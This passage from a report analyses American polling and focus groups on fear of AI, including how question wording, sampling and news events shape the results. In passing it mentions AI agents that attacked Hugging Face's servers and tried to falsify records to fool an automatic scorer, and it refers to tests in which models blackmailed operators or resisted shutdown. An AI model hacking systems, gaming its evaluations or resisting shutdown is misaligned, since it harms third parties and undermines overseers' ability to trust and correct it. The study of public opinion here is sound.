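For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

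Many also compared the incident to films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. In those stories machines turn on people, whereas the agents at OpenAI were trying to cheat on a test. Engagious summarises the incident as a model escaping, hacking others and "engaging in deception". Someone who hears that would probably imagine a machine lying to people. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents that wanted to falsify their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Participants may therefore have been right to believe that the incident happened but misunderstood why.

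The result is interesting but weak, because the attack was not the only change between the rounds.

| Part of the script | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear a catastrophe | Musk, Altman and Amodei are worried | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Science fiction | No open acknowledgement | Script admits that the danger sounds like Hollywood |
| Effect on people | AI makes people dumber | AI is dehumanising |

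Any of these changes could have helped. "Dehumanising" scored much better than "dumber", and a listener who has just agreed with one argument may be more open to the next. Admitting that the danger sounds like a film could have made sceptics less resistant, and Engagious suggests that the admission prompted people to name films. The second script no longer relied on three famous men whom some listeners may dislike. Perhaps conservatives would have responded just as well to a script that named nobody and left out Hugging Face.

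Engagious does not say how many people took part or give the dial scores. Focus groups usually have around ten people, so a few talkative or sceptical participants can change the result. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the scripts, and the people in the August sessions may have differed from those in July. More news about AI had also come out between the sessions. A firm that rewrites a message to make it more persuasive also has a reason to see improvement in the second version.

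The difference between liberals and conservatives is also hard to interpret. Axios (2026) reports that in a national poll, Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans, up from a gap of one point in 2024. Conservatives are not exactly the same group as Republicans, and people can think well of a company without believing its chief executive's predictions. Still, general distrust of the industry is a poor explanation for why the conservatives in the groups were harder to convince.

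Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy either. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed voters and found that they agreed more with cautious statements about AI than with positive ones. Only 38% agreed with the most popular positive statement, which came from Altman. So people do not simply reject whatever they hear about AI's future, and they may find bad news easier to believe.

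The focus groups suggest that an event that has already happened can persuade some people who dismiss executives' predictions. They do not show that a real incident persuades better than a laboratory test, because neither script is reported to have used a laboratory test. It is also unclear how much this persuasion matters for policy, because participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

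### What a proper trial would vary

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and randomly assign people to the versions. They could start with four scripts that differ only in their argument for taking catastrophes seriously. One would quote the executives, one would describe the Hugging Face attack, one would do both, and one would do neither. The remark about Hollywood would have to appear in all four scripts or in none. If the attack persuaded conservatives only when the script didn't quote the executives, the executives were probably the problem.

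A second comparison would vary the source. OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face have all published information about the attack, so researchers could truthfully attribute the facts common to all three accounts to any one of them. If people believe an account less when it comes from OpenAI, they are discounting the company's word, and if they believe it more, they are probably treating it as an admission. Based on the survey figures for experts and companies, we might expect people to believe METR more, but those figures are about who should make decisions, and few lay readers are likely to know what METR is.

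An experiment could test whether people react differently to a real attack than to a staged one. Two groups would read the same account of AI agents breaking into servers. Researchers would tell one group that the servers belonged to a real company and the other that testers had built them for an experiment. Participants should then say whether the attack happened, whether the publisher exaggerated it, whether a future catastrophe is plausible and how worried they are personally. Asking only about worry would not distinguish people who doubt the story from people who believe it and remain calm. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell the second group that the servers belonged to a real company.

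Such a trial would need far more people than a focus group. About 250 people per script would be enough for a simple comparison, as in a trial of headlines. Researchers would need about 500 liberals and 500 conservatives per script, or 2,000 people for two scripts, to test just as reliably whether the gap between the scripts is a quarter of a point larger for liberals than for conservatives.

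## How many people fear losing control of AI

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told one pollster that they were concerned AI might threaten human survival. In October, 33% told another that there was a high risk of AI causing human extinction. The figures differ mainly because the pollsters asked different questions, not because Americans became much calmer. Few questions in national polls isolate the fear of losing control of AI, which is the fear that safety tests are most likely to raise.

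### What the autumn polls asked

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) quotes the question behind the 73%: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. It is easy to express concern in response to this question because it covers any future system, sets no date and hedges twice, with "could" and "potentially". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still be somewhat concerned, because the outcome would be so bad.

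ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll for ABC and the Washington Post that asked people to rate the risk of various outcomes from the growth of AI. It found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction, close to the 38% in Quinnipiac's poll who were very concerned. A poll in May and June 2026 by The Argument, an American online magazine, found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely. Roughly a third of Americans therefore seem to hold this fear strongly, and another third or more seem to hold it weakly.

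Three other polls from these weeks ask more directly about control or are often cited in discussions of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation in Chicago. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, writes about a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. The headline presents this belief as terror, but most people also accept that a nuclear war could happen, and few of them are terrified day to day.

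| Poll (2026) | Question | Answer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Extinction from any cause |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, same poll | Greater concern: people using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so | 52% people, 33% agents | Misuse against loss of control |
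| CBS News and YouGov, 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry | Loss of control |
| Politico, September, in Landymore | Whether AI could destroy humanity | Most think so | Extinction from any cause |
| AP-NORC, October, in Los Angeles Times | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important | Loss of control, as a priority |
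| AP-NORC, same poll | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast | Pace |
| ABC News, 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction | 33% high | Extinction from any cause |
| ABC News, same poll | Risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% high | Misuse or loss of control |

The extinction questions do not specify how AI would end humanity, so a respondent who imagines terrorists using a chatbot to design a virus gives the same answer as one who imagines a machine that nobody can switch off. The hacking question is also ambiguous because the hacker could be a criminal using an AI tool or an AI agent that attacks without being told to.

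Quinnipiac made people choose between the two fears, and 52% chose human misuse while 33% chose autonomous agents. More than 33% may fear autonomous agents, because someone who is very afraid of both but slightly more afraid of people counts among the 52%. The result is therefore good evidence that human misuse is the greater fear, but it doesn't show how many people hold the lesser one. It also casts doubt on the assumption that the 73% were mainly thinking of rogue machines.

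The AP-NORC question mentions control directly, but it measures what people think the government should treat as important. A person can think it extremely important that inspectors check aircraft without being afraid to fly. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers, and the two concerns can mix. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control where AI was heading.

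People may think AI is developing too fast because of their children's schoolwork, their electricity bills or their jobs, rather than because they fear losing control of it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for American AI companies, 30% of respondents chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. These answers measure support for caution, whatever the reason for it, though they are sometimes cited as proof that people fear runaway AI.

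"Losing control" can also mean becoming dependent on AI that works as intended, a fear that tests of whether AI resists being switched off don't address. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Among people under 50, the figure was 67%.

### How wording changes the answers

Some differences between polls come from the answers they offer. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. Ipsos offered no middle answer in the October ABC poll, and 57% said AI was bad for society while 42% said it was good. Most of the gap between 9% and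 42% probably comes from people with mixed feelings having to choose a side in the Ipsos poll, rather than from growing enthusiasm.

Roser compared five such surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. This result is stronger than any single percentage because it does not depend on the wording of one question. However, the comparison covers general opinions of AI, so it cannot show how many people fear losing control of AI.

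The text before a question can affect answers as much as the response options do. In 2021 Pew introduced its question with a short definition, since dropped, that described AI programs as learning tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Speech recognition is a fairly harmless example, so some people may have reported less worry than they would have about AI in general. Slingshot Strategies quoted Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear warheads to its respondents. Placing that comparison before a question about extinction would risk making people more afraid than they were before the survey.

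Advocacy groups have a reason to introduce poll questions with information that favors their side, so it helps to read the full questionnaire before accepting a striking figure from one of them. Suppose a pollster first tells people that AI models have blackmailed their operators in tests, and then asks them to choose between "safety rules" and "letting companies decide". A large majority for rules would show how people respond to that argument, but not what they thought before the pollster called. People who want a few narrow rules would also have no way to say so.

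How to interpret a poll result also depends on the trade-off in the question. Quinnipiac found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This wording is better than mentioning no downside, but most respondents already wanted slower AI development, so they would happily accept it. Asking whether they would accept higher prices or fewer jobs would be a harder test of their support.

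Many people also have no settled opinion on whether AI will end humanity. When asked by telephone, they make up an answer in a few seconds from whatever comes to mind, such as a film, a headline or the previous question. The answer is honest but can easily change with the wording of the question, as the gap between 73% and 33% suggests. The low scores in the Rutgers knowledge quiz are another reason to expect this. Pollsters can test how firm an opinion is by asking the same people again after a few weeks, or by asking what they have done about it. None of the autumn polls in the table reports such a check.

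Online polls that anyone can join also suffer from careless answers. Roser left such polls out of his comparison and gives an extreme example, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a panel recruited at random. People who click through a survey for a small payment inflate the apparent support for almost any rare belief. YouGov, which conducts CBS's polls, uses a panel that people can join by themselves. It adjusts its samples carefully, but its figures are not directly comparable with those from Quinnipiac's telephone interviews.

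### Worried people who vote on other things

In The Argument's poll, 27% of respondents thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Even if everyone in that 6% thought extinction was likely, more than three-quarters of the people who thought so did not put AI in their top two.

Ranking inflation above extinction may not be irrational. The extinction question did not require people to give a date, so some may think extinction is likely, but a century away. Other respondents may doubt that any politician could prevent it. Still others probably do not believe it in the way they believe that their rent went up. The poll cannot show how many people fall into each group. This matters because someone who thinks politicians are powerless might respond to a credible plan, while someone who made up an answer on the spot probably would not.

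Polls on how much AI mattered to voters in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 produced results that seem impossible to reconcile. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Mills (2026) based a headline on that figure, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The magazine Reason had already taken the opposite view in *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

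Both figures can be right. Voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor, while Cygnal's 1% appears to come from a question that made respondents choose among issues. Nearly every issue scores high when people rate each one separately, but only the top few do when people have to rank them.

The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need. Data centres had become the subject of local disputes about electricity bills, land and how few jobs they bring. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. Voters also sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects. A person who voted to keep a data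 centre out of Ohio may have no view on whether a model would resist being switched off. NBC's question covered both AI and data centres, but Reason's summary called data centres alone "a top issue" for a majority.

AI ranked well behind the cost of living in other polls from around the election, including an AP-NORC survey reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. After the vote, Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,705 adults what the new Congress should focus on in its first 100 days. Nine in ten named living costs, and smaller shares named AI regulation, immigration reform or climate change, according to Anews' *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trumps Iran war* (2026).

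Fear of AI can matter politically even if few voters treat it as a priority. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters who don't base their vote on AI may still approve of a candidate who regulates it, though they are unlikely to punish one who does nothing. Neither party has much of an advantage to defend on the issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 28% said Democrats had the better approach to regulating AI and 20% said Republicans, while the rest chose neither or were unsure.

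### Whether the fear is growing

Two AI fears appeared in the top ten of Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears in 2026, the first year the survey included questions specifically about worries over AI. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report, announced in its headline that AI had entered the top ten for the first time, but the fears could have been just as common in 2025.

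The two entries on AI also concerned harm to politics (51.9% afraid or very afraid) and the economy (49.7%), not loss of control. They came third and seventh, behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and a new world war (58%). As Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy strach Amerykanów. AI znalazła się tuż obok widma wojny światowej* points out, the margin of error of 3.79 points makes it hard to rank places three to ten firmly.

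To detect a change, a pollster has to ask the same question in the same words. Even then, each poll has sampling error, the chance difference between the people interviewed and the whole population. The error in the difference between two polls of the same size is about 1.4 times the error in either one. The table's last column gives the smallest change that would be unlikely to arise by chance, at the usual 95% level. Gallup's figures on workers come from *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

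| Question | Earlier | Later | Change | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 | 2.3 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 | 3.7 |
| Quinnipiac: the same | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 | 3.7 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI harms society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 | 3.3 |
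| Gallup: workers who fear technology will make their job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) | +7 | 5.2 |

These thresholds assume simple random samples of 3,488 people for Pew, 1,397 for Quinnipiac, 1,705 for Reuters/Ipsos and 500 workers for Gallup, and that the two polls being compared are the same size. Real thresholds are higher because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds error. For example, Chapman's margin of error is about a third wider than it would be for a simple random sample of 1,221 people.

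Only two of the five changes are clearly larger than chance would produce. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series is just short of that threshold, and each poll would have needed about 2,000 people for a rise of that size to reach it. Reuters and Ipsos have also repeated the question since March 2026, and the most striking change in a series of several polls is more likely to be a fluke than the table's last column suggests.

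Pew's longer record gives even less support to the idea of a recent surge. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited, though that question included the definition. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, the same as in June 2026. The large rise therefore happened around the arrival of ChatGPT and the first public warnings about extinction, two years before most people could have heard of a model blackmailing anyone.

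### Whether test reports caused it

Quinnipiac's 11-point rise is the best evidence for the claim that reports of misbehaving models have frightened the public. The rise began just before the blackmail and shutdown stories of May 2025 and is far too large to be due to chance. But Pew asked a general question in June 2025, a few weeks after those stories, and found no more concern than in 2023. A year later it found hardly any more. If the stories had caused a large and lasting rise in fear, Pew should have detected some of it.

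Quinnipiac's later figures do not support the claim either. The share of respondents expecting more harm than good from AI was two points lower in September 2026 than in March, even though OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in between and Quinnipiac introduced the September results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Perhaps people separate harm in daily life from a distant catastrophe, in which case news about rogue agents would not change their answers to this question. None of the repeated questions in the table mentions loss of control, so they cannot show whether that fear has grown.

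The reports' effect also depends on how many people they reached. Most participants in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack a month after it happened. If one adult in five hears of a test, the story would have to turn a net 15% of them from unworried to worried, and keep them that way until the next poll, to raise a national figure by three points. That is possible, but in the experiments with warnings, average shifts were modest even among people who had just read several pages of alarming text.

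Meanwhile the same people were living through a good deal of other news:

- Executives of the leading AI companies called for slower development, and the president called warnings about AI a "hoax".
- A former Anthropic employee's warning spread widely on X.
- Job fears grew, as Gallup's figures show. In June, half of Americans feared that AI could cost someone in their household a job, according to London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*.
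- Data centres turned AI into a quarrel about local power bills.
- The country went through an election campaign and a war with Iran that raised fuel prices.

Each of these could make people gloomier about AI, and some may have made them gloomier about everything. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told the webinar that Mills covered that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about one specific thing AI had done. On the same panel, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily linked the mood to old distrust of social media companies and to executives' warnings about jobs and other risks.

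Worry about AI differs by party. According to the title of a September 2026 Pew report, Democrats were "now" more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Members of both parties could read the same test reports, so the reports alone don't explain the gap well. A Republican president's dismissal of the warnings explains it better, although Democrats and Republicans may also follow different news.

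The polls cannot separate these causes, and more polls of the same kind would not help. Each poll samples new people and records what they think, but usually not what they have read. When average opinion changes, researchers have no comparison group of similar Americans who missed the test reports but lived through everything else.

The causes also affect each other. An executive who calls for a slowdown may cite his company's own tests, and a voter who becomes worried after hearing the speech has been influenced by those tests without having read about them. A reader may remember the blackmail story only because layoffs had already made AI a sore subject. Even a complete list of what people had read would not show exactly how much each cause contributed to their fear.

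Pollsters can better estimate how a test affects fear when the story breaks in the middle of a survey. If interviews run over ten days and a test makes headlines on the fifth, they can compare people who answered before with people who answered after. The comparison works only if the two groups are alike and no other big AI story appears in the same days, and in the autumn of 2026 there was one almost every week. It would also capture only the first few days of any effect. To learn whether people's fear lasts, pollsters would have to follow the same people for months, because separate samples can't show how individuals change.

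### Other countries

Americans' views of AI differ from those of the world as a whole. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, though worry was high in Western countries. Optimism and worry can coexist, since a person may expect better medicine from AI and still be afraid of it.

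Germans in Brauner and colleagues' study leaned towards expecting a loss of control over AI, so the fear is not limited to Americans. However, the study's average ratings can't be converted into a percentage to compare with Quinnipiac's 73%.

In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with about 50% in Italy and 16% in South Korea. The interviews took place before the stories about the blackmail and shutdown tests appeared, so those tests can't explain the difference between Italy and South Korea.
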